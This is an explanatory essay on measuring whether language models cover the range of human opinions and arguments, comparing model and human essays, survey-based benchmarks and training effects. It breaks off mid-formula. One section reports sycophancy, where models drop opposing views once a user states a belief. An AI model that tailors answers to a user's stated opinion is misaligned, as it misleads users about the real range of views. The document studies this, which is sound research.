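# Whether language models can simulate the diversity of human opinions and argument types

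## What would it mean for a model to cover the range of human opinion?

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that write text in response to a request. People use them to get opinions and arguments, among other things. For example, a student wants objections to an essay, a company wants to know how customers might react to a product, and a government office wants to anticipate what the public will say about a proposed rule. These users need some of the range of answers that people would give, rather than one good answer. Several research groups have tried to find out how much of that range the models produce. Their results depend on what counts as a different answer, whose answers serve as the comparison, and what the output is for.

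### How a language model produces an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next in a text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a model continuing "The study found that", which might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men", and smaller shares on thousands of other tokens. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer ends. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text, which is why the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats a language model as a joint probability distribution over sequences of tokens. Strictly speaking, a model therefore has a distribution over possible answers to a contested question rather than a single opinion, and each run draws one of those answers.

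Researchers call the drawing step sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. At temperature t, the program raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If three candidate words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes these to about 47%, 33% and 19%, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely word approaches 100%.

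Raising the temperature does little to widen the range of opinions a model produces, partly because the setting affects the choice of words, and the same argument can be worded in many ways. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) also gives a mathematical reason. In most contexts grammar and sense rule out nearly all tokens, but a model still assigns each of them a small probability, and a higher temperature raises all these probabilities together. In the simplified case the paper analyses, as temperature increases, the share of the target distribution that the model reaches commonly rises at first, peaks, and then falls below its level at temperature 1.

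Experiments also suggest that raising the temperature does not reliably make output more diverse. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that conversations between models generally had the widest spread of meaning at intermediate temperatures and a narrower spread at the highest. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 for seven models on 100 open-ended questions and found a negligible effect on the diversity of opinions. Some newer models do not let users set the temperature. Barolo notes that GPT-5 lacks the setting, and Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*.

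A prompt is the text a model receives before it starts to write, and it shifts the probability of everything that follows. Three kinds of prompt matter here. A plain prompt contains only the question. A diversity instruction adds a request to vary the claims, reasons or style. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a described person, such as a retired nurse in Ohio.

The distribution comes from two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers train the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, first by training it on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Then, in the usual version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several responses to the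 same prompt. Developers train a second network to predict these preferences, and adjust the model so that responses the network scores highly become more probable.

If a question appears in the training text with many different answers, pre-training pushes the model towards giving each answer about as often as people wrote it. Preference training instead combines the judgements of many annotators into one signal and makes answers that score well on it more likely. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) hypothesised in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that current post-training therefore narrows the distribution of answers, and their early survey comparisons were mostly consistent with this.

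### Four levels at which arguments differ

Two answers to a question can take different sides. They can also take the same side but defend different main arguments, where a main argument is the overall claim of an essay or comment. They can share a main argument but support it with different sub-arguments, which are single reasons, pieces of evidence or qualifications. They can share both and still differ in rhetorical form, which includes the order of the moves, the style and the argument frame. An argument frame is the kind of consideration an argument appeals to, such as cost, safety or personal experience.

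The table illustrates all four levels with an invented question about whether a town library should stop charging fines for overdue books. Each row gives two invented answers that agree on everything in the rows above but differ at the level named.

| Level | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Side | Keep the fines. | Abolish them. |
| Main argument (both would abolish) | Collecting the fines costs more than they bring in. | Fines drive poor families away from the library. |
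| Sub-argument (both say fines drive poor families away) | Most of the blocked library cards belong to two poor neighbourhoods. | A parent with four children can owe a day's food money after one missed week. |
| Rhetorical form (both cite the blocked cards) | The writer states the claim, gives the count of blocked cards as a matter of fairness, and ends with a proposal. | The writer begins with a boy at the desk whose card no longer works, concedes that books must come back, then gives the count, and states the claim last. |

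*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), one of the main comparisons of human and model essays, uses levels like these. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers placed each essay on a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. They extracted one main argument and a list of sub-arguments from each essay. For structure, they labelled each paragraph by its role (thesis, support, counterclaim, rebuttal, concession, reframing, implication or proposal) and its mode of writing (argumentation, exposition, narration or description).

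Distinguishing these levels matters because essays can vary at one level and be alike at the next. A hundred essays on library fines could split evenly between the two sides and still contain only two main arguments. Kim and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. When instructed to be diverse, models supported the debate proposition in 49.6% of essays, compared with 49.7% for human writers, but their main arguments matched the human ones much less closely. The models would have passed a test that measured only the side taken, as many opinion surveys do.

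### Three senses of pluralism

Even with the levels settled, "covering the range" can describe several different achievements. Sorensen and colleagues separate three, which most later work has adopted.

*Overton pluralism* is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. The window for a question is the set of all its reasonable answers, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if it presents the whole set, either as separate responses or combined into one. On library fines, it would present the cost argument, the fairness argument and the case for keeping the fines. The known danger is false balance, where a weakly supported view gets as much space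 as a strongly supported one. Stating how much support each view has would help, although Sorensen and colleagues noted that models at the time did this badly.

*Steerable pluralism* concerns whether a model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when told to. The perspective can be a value, a school of thought or a group of people. A model asked to argue as a librarian who wants to keep the fines should produce what such a librarian would say. A change in the output is not enough to show that the model has succeeded. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, that a model may react strongly to a group label by exaggerating differences that the group's actual members do not show.

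A model has *distributional pluralism* relative to a population if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. If 60% of the town would abolish the fines, 30% would keep them and 10% would cap them, 100 runs of the model should give those answers roughly 60, 30 and 10 times. Applying this definition requires a target population and data on what its members think, and such data often do not exist for open-ended questions. A model that fits the definition also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

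A model can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case in which respondents divide 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers while a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, the model is off by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet it leaves out the view of one respondent in ten. Conversely, a list that gives every view one entry doesn't show how common each is. Even with a perfectly proportional model, ten draws would miss a view held by 2% of people about 82% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may be unable to satisfy both the Overton and the distributional definitions.

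Covering the range of human arguments is closest to the Overton sense, but the Overton window includes only views that have some evidence or many people behind them. Studies that compare model output with human writing count everything the writers argued, including claims that only one person made. For arguments, as opposed to survey answers, I think this stricter standard is more sensible, because a single well-informed objection can be worth more than a popular one.

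Researchers have studied this sense, Overton pluralism, least. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work available up to October 2026 and sorted the studies that named both a goal and a human population to compare against. They assigned studies to distributional pluralism 18 times, steerable pluralism 16 times and Overton pluralism four times.

### What different uses require

Brainstorming needs range above all. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) studied it with ideas for fitness products in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. They reason that later screening can improve the candidates on a list but cannot restore the ones that never reached it, and the same applies to arguments. They also distinguish variety within one session from variety between sessions. A single user sees only the first. If a hundred users all get the same varied list, each may be satisfied even though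 the group has explored very little.

Writers who already have a position mostly need steerability, since they want good support for that position rather than a survey of the alternatives. Range matters earlier, while a writer is still deciding what to argue, and it also matters for readers. Kim and colleagues worry that if many people draft with models that all suggest the same plausible points, public debate could narrow even though each essay reads well.

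Synthetic focus groups and surveys, in which a model plays the respondents, are the most demanding uses. The model has to represent each participant faithfully, and if a client will read the results as shares of a market or an electorate, it also has to get the proportions right. It cannot do that if it leaves out a view that people hold. Yao describes broad coverage as necessary but not sufficient for faithful simulation.

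Public consultation is a different case, because the proportion of people who hold each view matters less. When a US federal agency proposes a regulation, it publishes the draft, invites comments from anyone, and considers them before issuing the final rule. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million such comments from 44 agencies. Citizens now use models to help write comments, and officials use them to help sort submissions and anticipate the public's response. A 2017 proceeding on internet regulation drew about 25 million comments, many of them from organised campaigns that handed out template text, so the number of comments for each view reflects campaign organisation as much as public opinion. Courts also expect agencies to respond to significant comments, and a comment can be significant even if only one person makes it. Comments can also change the wording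 of a rule. Where agencies added new provisions, *DOCKET* found that 26% of the comments matched to those provisions had their wording taken directly into the text. An official who uses a model to foresee objections therefore needs it to produce rare technical objections as well as common ones, including those that unions, companies and private individuals would raise.

### Two ways to fail

Researchers compare a model's output with a human reference set, which is a collection of people's answers to the same question. Coverage is the share of human positions in that set that the model also produces. A model can also produce positions that nobody holds, so researchers separately measure match rate, the share of the model's positions that match a human one.

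A high match rate does not guarantee high coverage, nor does high coverage guarantee a high match rate. Suppose people hold ten distinct positions on library fines. A model that offers only the most popular one has a perfect match rate but covers 10% of the positions. A model that offers forty positions, eight of which match eight different human ones, has 80% coverage but a match rate of 20%. Asking for more variety can move a model from the first case towards the second, and a count of its distinct positions would show only an improvement, even though the match rate fell.

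Both failures appear in one debate from Kim and colleagues' collection, on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Nine people had written answers. Given a plain prompt, all five models gave the same main argument as two of the nine, that people should keep the hygiene that prevents disease and drop the neurotic pursuit of sterility. Another writer argued that religious purification rituals are a search for the sacred and more than a matter of wellness or neurosis. None of the models' representative answers included that point, though one model did make it when given a diversity instruction. One model also argued that obsessive cleanliness gets in the way of authentic human connection. None of the nine writers had said this, but they are a small sample, and other people may well believe it.

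How much each failure matters depends on the use. Someone brainstorming can quickly discard a useless suggestion but can't notice that a useful one is missing. For a firm that reports the results of a simulated focus group, an invented complaint may be the worse error, since the client could redesign a product to fix a problem that no real customer has.

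## How is the range of opinions measured?

To find out whether a model omits or invents positions, researchers must first turn essays and comments into positions they can count. They usually collect human answers to a question, extract the claims, decide which claims are the same, group the matching ones, and score the model's answers against those groups. Each step involves judgement calls, some of which can change a score severalfold.

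### Collecting the answers

Kim and colleagues took their human essays from two American publications. In Room for Debate, a New York Times series that ended in 2018, several invited writers each answered a question in a short essay (median 352 words). In Boston Review's forums, commissioned writers reply to a lead essay at greater length (median 1,150 words). The researchers dropped debates whose answers depend on fast-changing events, because a model trained years later might answer those differently for reasons unrelated to diversity. This left 195 Times debates, split almost evenly between yes-or-no and open-ended questions, with 1,039 essays, or about five writers per debate. It also left 61 Boston Review forums with 448 essays, or about seven writers per forum.

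Five models then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. The prompts told them to write as if on the day the debate appeared, without hindsight. There were three conditions:

- With the plain prompt, a model wrote each essay in a separate run.
- With the diversity instruction, it wrote a whole set of essays in one response, and the prompt asked it to vary the stance, central claim, reasons and structure as much as possible.
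- In the third condition, the prompt supplied one human writer's main argument, background and tone, and the model wrote the essay from that writer's perspective.

In the Times debates, each model wrote as many essays as there were human writers. This keeps the comparison fair, since a model that writes more essays has more chances to match a human position. For the plain prompt, however, the researchers reduced each model's essays to one representative argument, taken from the centre of its most common cluster. The plain-prompt results therefore compare a few human writers with one argument from each of five models. They show how much the models resemble one another, but not how much each model's arguments vary from run to run.

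### Deciding which arguments match

A smaller Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the arguments from every essay. One of the researchers checked the results for 30 human-written essays. The model had identified all 30 main arguments correctly, all 134 sub-arguments it listed were in the essays, and it had missed no important ones.

Deciding which arguments are the same is harder. The researchers used the same model as a judge to compare the main arguments in a debate two at a time and give each pair one of four labels. The examples below are shortened from pairs on which the judge and the human annotators agreed.

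| Label | Meaning | One argument | Another argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | The same claim in different words | Makers of internet-connected devices must build in security and protect privacy. | Makers of such devices must build in security and give users clear control of their data. |
| Strong overlap | The same core proposal, with additions on at least one side | People should eat seafood lower in the food chain, with better regulation and transparency. | People should eat seafood lower in the food chain and not rely on eco-labels. |
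| Weak overlap | The same general stance, but a different central claim | A well-planned vegan diet is healthy for most people. | A strict vegan diet does not suit everyone, because people's bodies differ. |
| Different | No shared stance, or opposite positions | Cap-and-trade is an ineffective and unfair way to address climate change. | Cap-and-trade is the only feasible way for the US to cut emissions deeply. |

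Sharing a topic doesn't count as overlap, since every argument in a debate answers the same question. Under the judge's instructions, sharing a goal named in the question doesn't count either. If the question is how to reduce traffic, two writers who both want less traffic have only accepted its premise. The instructions are not quite consistent, because one of their examples gives "weak overlap" to two traffic proposals that share only that goal. This has little effect on the main results, which count only "equivalent" and "strong overlap" as a match.

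Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 pairs to test the scale. They gave the same label to 72% of pairs. Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. When the researchers merged the top two labels and the bottom two, agreement rose to 90% and κ to 0.80. The judge's labels matched each researcher's on 93% of pairs after merging, but on only 69% and 63% before. Labels from both people and the judge are therefore fairly reliable on whether two arguments substantially overlap, but much less reliable on whether they are equivalent or merely close.

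Comparing every pair of arguments also becomes expensive, since n arguments form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The sub-arguments from 30 debates required 294,765 comparisons, which cost about $300, so Kim and colleagues analysed sub-arguments in only part of their collection.

### The unique rate

The pairwise labels are enough to compute the unique rate, which is the share of arguments in a group that no other argument in an equally sized sample of that group substantially repeats. Suppose a group has n arguments, and argument i matches dᵢ of the others. At sample size m, the unique rate is:

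Uₘ = (1/n) × Σᵢ [ C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1) ]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. The fraction in brackets is the probability that argument i has no match in a random sample that contains it. There are C(n − 1, m − 1) ways to choose the rest of the sample, and C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) of them include no argument that matches i. The formula averages this probability over all n arguments.

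For example, suppose five people write about library fines. Two argue that collecting the fines costs more than it brings in, and the other three each make an argument nobody else makes. At sample size 5, everyone is in the sample. The two matching arguments score 0 and the other three score 1, so the unique rate is 3/5, or 0.6. At sample size 3, each matching argument can be sampled with six different pairs of other arguments. Three of those pairs leave out the argument it matches, so it scores 0.5. The unique rate is then (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5, or 0.8.

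The share of arguments that are unique depends partly on sample size, because a smaller sample gives arguments fewer chances to repeat each other. A fair comparison needs the same sample size for people and models. To compare people with plain-prompt models, Kim and colleagues used a sample size of five, or the number of human writers if that was lower. At that size, 65.3% of human main arguments in the Times debates were unique, compared with 61.9% of the same arguments when all the writers in each debate were counted.

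The unique rate doesn't show how many positions a group holds. In a sample of 10 arguments, the rate is zero whether they are five matching pairs or ten copies of one argument. The rate also doesn't show whether anyone believes the arguments, since a model that gave five unrelated and absurd answers would score a perfect 1.

### Coverage and match rate

To compute coverage and match rate, Kim and colleagues group matching human arguments into clusters and do the same with the model's arguments. A human cluster counts as covered if at least one model argument substantially overlaps it, and a model cluster counts as matched if it substantially overlaps at least one human cluster. Both measures count clusters, so an argument that three writers share has the same weight as one that only a single writer makes.

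Earlier research on summarising arguments often gave rare arguments less weight, or none. Key Point Analysis, for example, is the task of condensing many comments into a short list of points that people make repeatedly. *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues, 2024) found that both specialised programs and ChatGPT did worse on arguments that few people shared. One standard dataset for the task excluded such arguments.

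Van der Meer and colleagues also scored the generated lists with graded versions of precision and recall. For recall, they found the most similar generated point for each human point and averaged the similarity scores. For precision, they found the most similar human point for each generated point and averaged those scores. This avoids a sharp cut-off between match and no match, but a list that half-resembles all ten human positions would get the same recall as one that states five of them exactly and misses the rest completely.

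### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Another approach lets the people who hold the views do the grouping and scoring. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a test, OvertonBench, in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They had first tried entailment models, which judge whether one text implies another, but these failed on longer texts and on sentences with several claims.

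For the final study they recruited 1,208 people in the US, with a mix of age, gender, ethnicity and party that matched the population. The study used 60 questions. Fifteen concerned political disputes such as the death penalty and tariffs, and 45 concerned values and everyday life, such as whether piracy is theft or whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each participant answered three questions, so each question had about 60 participants. For each question, a participant did three things:

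1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated each from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their perspective.
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other people, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.

The researchers then used the votes to sort participants into groups, with a method adapted from Polis, a platform for large public discussions. The method groups people who voted similarly on the statements they had both seen, and it chooses the number of groups separately for each question. Each group counts as one viewpoint. A model's answer covers a group if the group's average rating of the answer is at least 4. Coverage for a question is the fraction of groups covered, and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. A weighted version uses the share of participants in covered groups instead.

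Weighting the score by group size can change it widely. On whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights, the votes produced six groups. One group, about 61% of participants, wants stricter laws to reduce violence. Another, about 5%, accepts some regulation but affirms the right to own guns. An answer that represents only these two groups scores 0.33 unweighted, because it covers two of six, but about 0.66 weighted. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores, and the other seven models covered none of the six groups.

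Over all 60 questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues report scores of 0.35 to 0.41 for the eight models after adjusting for question difficulty, with DeepSeek V3 scoring highest. A model that represented exactly one group per question would score 0.169. When the researchers counted a group as covered if any of the eight models' answers represented it, coverage rose to 0.687, leaving almost a third of the viewpoints uncovered.

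A model that represented only the largest group on every question would get a weighted score of 0.524. Only one of the eight models, DeepSeek V3 at 0.530, scored higher. The researchers suggest that people in large groups may disagree more about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

An answer can score well below 1 even if it includes every view, because a participant who finds their view in one paragraph of a balanced overview may feel only partly represented and give the overview a 3. Participants rated only model answers, so it is unclear how well a good overview by a human writer would score. OvertonBench scores just one answer from each model per question, whereas Kim and colleagues score sets of essays that each defend one position, so coverage scores from the two studies are not comparable.

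Representing many views is also different from seeming neutral. An earlier study, which shared seven models and 15 questions with OvertonBench, asked people to compare model answers for political slant. Models that seemed more neutral tended to have lower coverage (r = −0.41). One possible reason is that a bland centrist answer offends few people but also represents few people's views. With only seven models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance more than a third of the time, so this is weak evidence for a trade-off. It is better evidence that a developer can't use a neutrality score in place of a coverage score.

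The ranking of models also depends on the questions. On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest coverage and DeepSeek V3 the lowest. On the questions about values and everyday life, DeepSeek V3 was first and o4-mini was second to last.

### Distance between embeddings

Some measures take less work because they compare embeddings and skip extracting and matching claims. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with related content usually get similar lists. Each list defines a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar the texts are. Subtracting the cosine from 1 gives a distance, which is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts whose embeddings are at right angles.

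The average pairwise distance is the mean distance between all pairs of answers. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) generated ten responses to each marketing prompt, converted each response into 1,024 numbers, and averaged the distances over the 45 pairs. A higher average is supposed to indicate more diverse answers.

The distance between two arguments' embeddings can overstate or understate how much their points differ. A newspaper column about a boy whose library card has stopped working and a council memo that counts blocked cards might both conclude that fines keep poor families away, but their embeddings could be far apart because they share few words and differ in tone and genre. "Fines keep poor families away" and "fines do not keep poor families away" contradict each other, but their embeddings could be close because they have almost the same wording and topic. An embedding reflects vocabulary,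 subject and style as well as the point, so you can't tell from a single distance which of these differs.

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) tried average embedding similarity as a measure of how much the opinions of different roles varied, but abandoned it because it was too sensitive to word choice. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) is a benchmark for such measures, but it uses the Wikipedia topic of a sentence as a stand-in for its meaning. A measure could do well on that benchmark and still fail on a debate, where every answer has the same topic.

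Embedding similarity scores are also hard to interpret. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that the average similarity between answers fell by 0.2 from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but the researchers could conclude only that diversity had increased to some degree. They preferred to count distinct claims, which shows how many more there are and what they are. Embedding distance is useful as a quick check for near-identical answers, but it can't establish that a model covers more positions.

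### Errors by the judge model

Studies that count claims usually rely on a language model to decide which ones match, but models can mistake new wording for a new opinion. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSPECTRA*. They took opinions from the debating site Kialo, had GPT-4o rewrite each in several ways, and mixed the versions into paragraphs. Twelve models then counted the distinct opinions in each paragraph. The best model got the exact number 36.2% of the time, compared with 44.0% for people. On the 47 paragraphs that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high.

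These models are from the GPT-4o generation, and current ones probably count opinions better. But the low human score suggests that it is often unclear whether something counts as one opinion or two. If so, a better judge would have limited benefit.

If human writers vary their wording more than models do, a judge that too readily counts statements of the same opinion as different will do so more often with the human ones and exaggerate the gap between people and models. The extraction step in Kim and colleagues' procedure reduces this risk, because the judge compares one-sentence summaries in similar language instead of the original essays. But their check on 100 pairs gives only an overall agreement figure, so it can't show whether the judge is equally strict with human and model arguments. The judge also belongs to the same family as one of the five models in the study.

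Judges are less reliable for rhetorical form. Two of the researchers labelled 83 paragraphs by argumentative role, such as support, concession or proposal, and chose exactly the same labels for 54.2% of them. The judge matched their final agreed labels 51.3% of the time. Exact agreement is harder because a paragraph can have several roles, but results about rhetorical form still deserve more caution than results about main arguments.

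Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tried replacing their human raters with a model. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and that person's ratings of seven answers, and asked it to predict the person's rating of an eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than guessing the average of the person's other ratings, which was off by 0.70.

Ranking all eight models by the automated judge's predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. This is mostly because of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked second to last and the judge ranked first. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 between automated and human scores, but they calculated it by replacing the human ratings of one model at a time and keeping the human ratings for the other seven.

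The researchers used this judge to score three newer models on the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188. Given an error of 0.10 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the differences between Grok 4 or GPT-5.1 and most of the older models are too small to mean much.

### How finely to divide the positions

A set of arguments can be divided into a few broad positions or many narrow ones, and this choice affects the scores more than anything else. Kim and colleagues measured how many sub-arguments were unique among essays that shared a main argument, using two thresholds for a match. When both "equivalent" and "strong overlap" counted as a match, 41.0% of human sub-arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of model sub-arguments generated with a plain prompt. When only "equivalent" counted, the figures rose to 94.9% and 60.6%.

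The gap between people and models was similar both times, at 32 and 34 percentage points. But a reader who saw only the second pair of numbers might conclude that models produce plenty of variety. The threshold matters just as much when comparing human and model reasons. On average, 43.8% of a side's sub-arguments had a match on the other side at the looser threshold, and 9.7% did at the stricter one.

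Grouping sub-arguments adds a further problem, because A can match B and B can match C without A matching C. In 16 debates, when A overlapped substantially with B and B with C, A overlapped substantially with C only 64% of the time. Kim and colleagues form clusters by linking every matching pair, so a chain of close matches can put quite different reasons into the same cluster. Large clusters of this kind would inflate a model's coverage score, since the model would need to match only one member to get credit for the whole cluster. The unique rate avoids this problem because it uses the pairs directly.

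OvertonBench groups people by how they voted on each other's statements, and the groups seem to reflect real differences. People approved 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group, but only 49% of those from outside it. Among the political questions, the number of groups ranges from three, on transgender rights, to 19, on firing government workers.

Some groups are also very small. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of the eight groups and so scored 0.5, but those four groups contained 6.8% of participants, about four people. In the unweighted score, one person's rating can count as much as the average rating of a far larger group. Counting groups equally fits the aim of including rare views, but it makes the score for any single question unreliable.

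### Whose answers are in the reference set

A model is counted as missing an opinion only if someone in the human reference set expressed it, and that set is never a complete sample of human opinion. Newspaper and magazine editors choose contributors who will disagree with one another in interesting ways. Five randomly chosen readers would probably repeat each other more often than those contributors do, so the human unique rate in Kim and colleagues' study is a demanding standard. That standard suits someone who wants a model to replace a panel of commentators, but it is too high for someone who wants to simulate ordinary respondents.

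Comparing a model with only five writers also makes its match rate unfairly low, since other people may often make some of the unmatched arguments. Some researchers therefore score a second group of human answers in the same way to see how often people match one another.

OvertonBench draws on a broader population, but its samples are small too. With about 60 people per question, a sample would miss a view held by 2% of Americans around 30% of the time. Views that are common only outside the US may not appear at all. For the 45 questions about values and everyday life, a GPT model also wrote the first statements that early participants voted on, so it helped shape the groups people sorted themselves into.

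Editors don't select comments from the public, but these comments come from people and organisations that chose to write in, and they are harder to score. In van der Meer and colleagues' comparison of datasets, annotators matched arguments to key points with an agreement (κ) of 0.50 to 0.82 on a filtered collection of debate arguments. A related measure of agreement was only 0.35 for citizens' comments on COVID-19 policy.

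## Why do models give the same few arguments when nobody asks for variety?

With a plain prompt, models from different companies nearly always make the same main argument. Kim and colleagues found that 65.3% of human main arguments in the Times debates were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of model arguments. In the longer Boston Review forums, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%, and the human figure was higher in 58 of the 61 forums.

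One Times debate asked what is lost and gained as Silicon Valley shapes Washington. All five models answered that people from the technology industry help modernise government services, but that the industry's influence threatens democratic accountability. Human writers made other arguments. One said the industry's lack of demographic diversity blinds it to many citizens' needs, another that the visa programme it lobbies for often displaces American workers, and a third that its lobbying is much like that of any other innovative industry.

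### How narrow are the answers?

The 3.4% figure comes from comparing only the most typical argument from each model. At that rate, a model's most typical argument differs from all the others in roughly one debate out of six. This is strong evidence that the models share the same typical argument, but we can infer little from it about how often each model gives a different one.

Suppose each of five models argues in 70% of its runs that library fines cost more than they bring in, and makes a different one-off argument in each remaining run. Representing each model by its most common argument would give a unique rate of zero, but if you drew one essay at random from each model, about 30% of the arguments would be unique. People would look narrow too if each of five similar towns were represented by its most popular argument, since that argument would probably be the same in all five.

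Other research suggests that single models do repeat themselves. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that a model tends to give similar answers when given the same open-ended request again, and that different models also give strikingly similar answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked for a story that begins "Without a goodbye", and in three separate answers a woman named Elara vanished and left one side of the bed cold. Neither result measures how often a model changes its main argument on a contested question.

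The argument that models share is usually one that people also make. In the Times debates, 77% of the models' representative arguments substantially overlapped with at least one human argument from the same debate. With a plain prompt, models often match a human argument but cover few of the different arguments people make. A typical debate had about five writers, and about three of them made an argument that no other writer made. If five models all give the same argument, they leave out most of these positions.

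Model essays also took strong stances less often. In the yes-or-no debates, 63.4% of them were strongly for or against the proposition, compared with 76.1% of human essays. The exact size of this gap is uncertain because the model that labelled the stances agreed with a human annotator on only 70% of a sample of 20 essays. Model essays supported the proposition 56.1% of the time and opposed it 34.5% of the time, compared with 49.7% and 43.1% for human essays. These percentages pool 97 debates, so they don't show how much the model essays disagreed within each debate. The totals could look the same if the models all supported the proposition in some debates and all opposed it in others.

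### Memory of the debates and the wording of the prompt

The models may have seen the original debates during training. To test whether this explains the convergence, Kim and colleagues looked separately at the six newest Boston Review forums, from May 2025 to February 2026. In these, 84.0% of human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of model arguments.

This check is limited because the models' training cutoffs differ and some are unknown. All six forums appeared after the cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only one appeared clearly after the cutoff for GPT-5.5 and only one clearly after the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.7. The makers of DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 don't disclose their cutoffs. The gap between people and models was 48 percentage points in these six forums, compared with 60 in the full set. With only six forums, that difference could easily be chance. It could also mean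 that familiarity with the older debates explains a little of the convergence, though clearly not most of it.

The prompt probably also contributes to the sameness. Every model had to write an essay of about 350 words, grounded in evidence and reasoning, and assume the knowledge of a thoughtful, well-informed person at the time. Unlike the human writers, the models had no jobs, loyalties or experiences of their own to bring to the question. Five capable people all writing as a generic well-informed commentator would probably agree more than the Times contributors did.

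### What happens when the user reveals a belief

People often include their own opinion when they ask a question. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects coverage. Its framework, PluralEval, takes its human reference set from about 1,200 Reddit threads in forums on economics, politics and personal disputes. In the personal disputes forum, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

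The researchers split each comment into single opinions, grouped those that made the same point, and summarized each group. They then asked a model for a set number of opinions that people might hold, such as ten, in one response. They used a judge model to check which of the human opinions the response included. This differs from a plain prompt because the user explicitly asks for several views.

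When the prompt also revealed what the user believed, coverage fell, mainly because the models left out opposing opinions. Researchers call the tendency to go along with a user's views sycophancy. A student who writes "I think library fines are unfair, so what would people say about them?" can therefore expect fewer defences of fines than one who asks neutrally. The coverage test used only threads with many contradictory opinions, so the effect may differ where people mostly agree.

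Revealing a belief also made GPT-4.1 worse at judging which opinions were popular. In one test on personal disputes, it had to pick which of two opinions had received more votes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. It was right 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% when the prompt included a belief, as Mundada and colleagues report in their replies to the paper's reviewers.

The coverage scores are probably somewhat too high. When two people checked 100 of the judge's decisions, they agreed with 80%, and in most of the errors the judge had accepted an opinion that was on the same topic but made a slightly different point. Reddit users are also far from representative of the public.

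Mundada and colleagues attribute the sycophancy to preference training. That is plausible, since people may rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them. But the study did not compare models before and after post-training, so its experiments can't show which stage of training is responsible.

### How training turns small preferences into large ones

Most explanations of why models converge on a few arguments start with preference training, in which a model learns to maximise a score called the reward. If only the reward counted, the model would do best by giving the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that training on reward alone therefore destroys the model's distribution of answers.

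To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analysed what a model would do if this training worked perfectly. Let π(a) be the probability of answer a under the reference model and R(a) its reward. After training, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers is:

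P(a) / P(b) = [π(a) / π(b)] × exp([R(a) − R(b)] / β)

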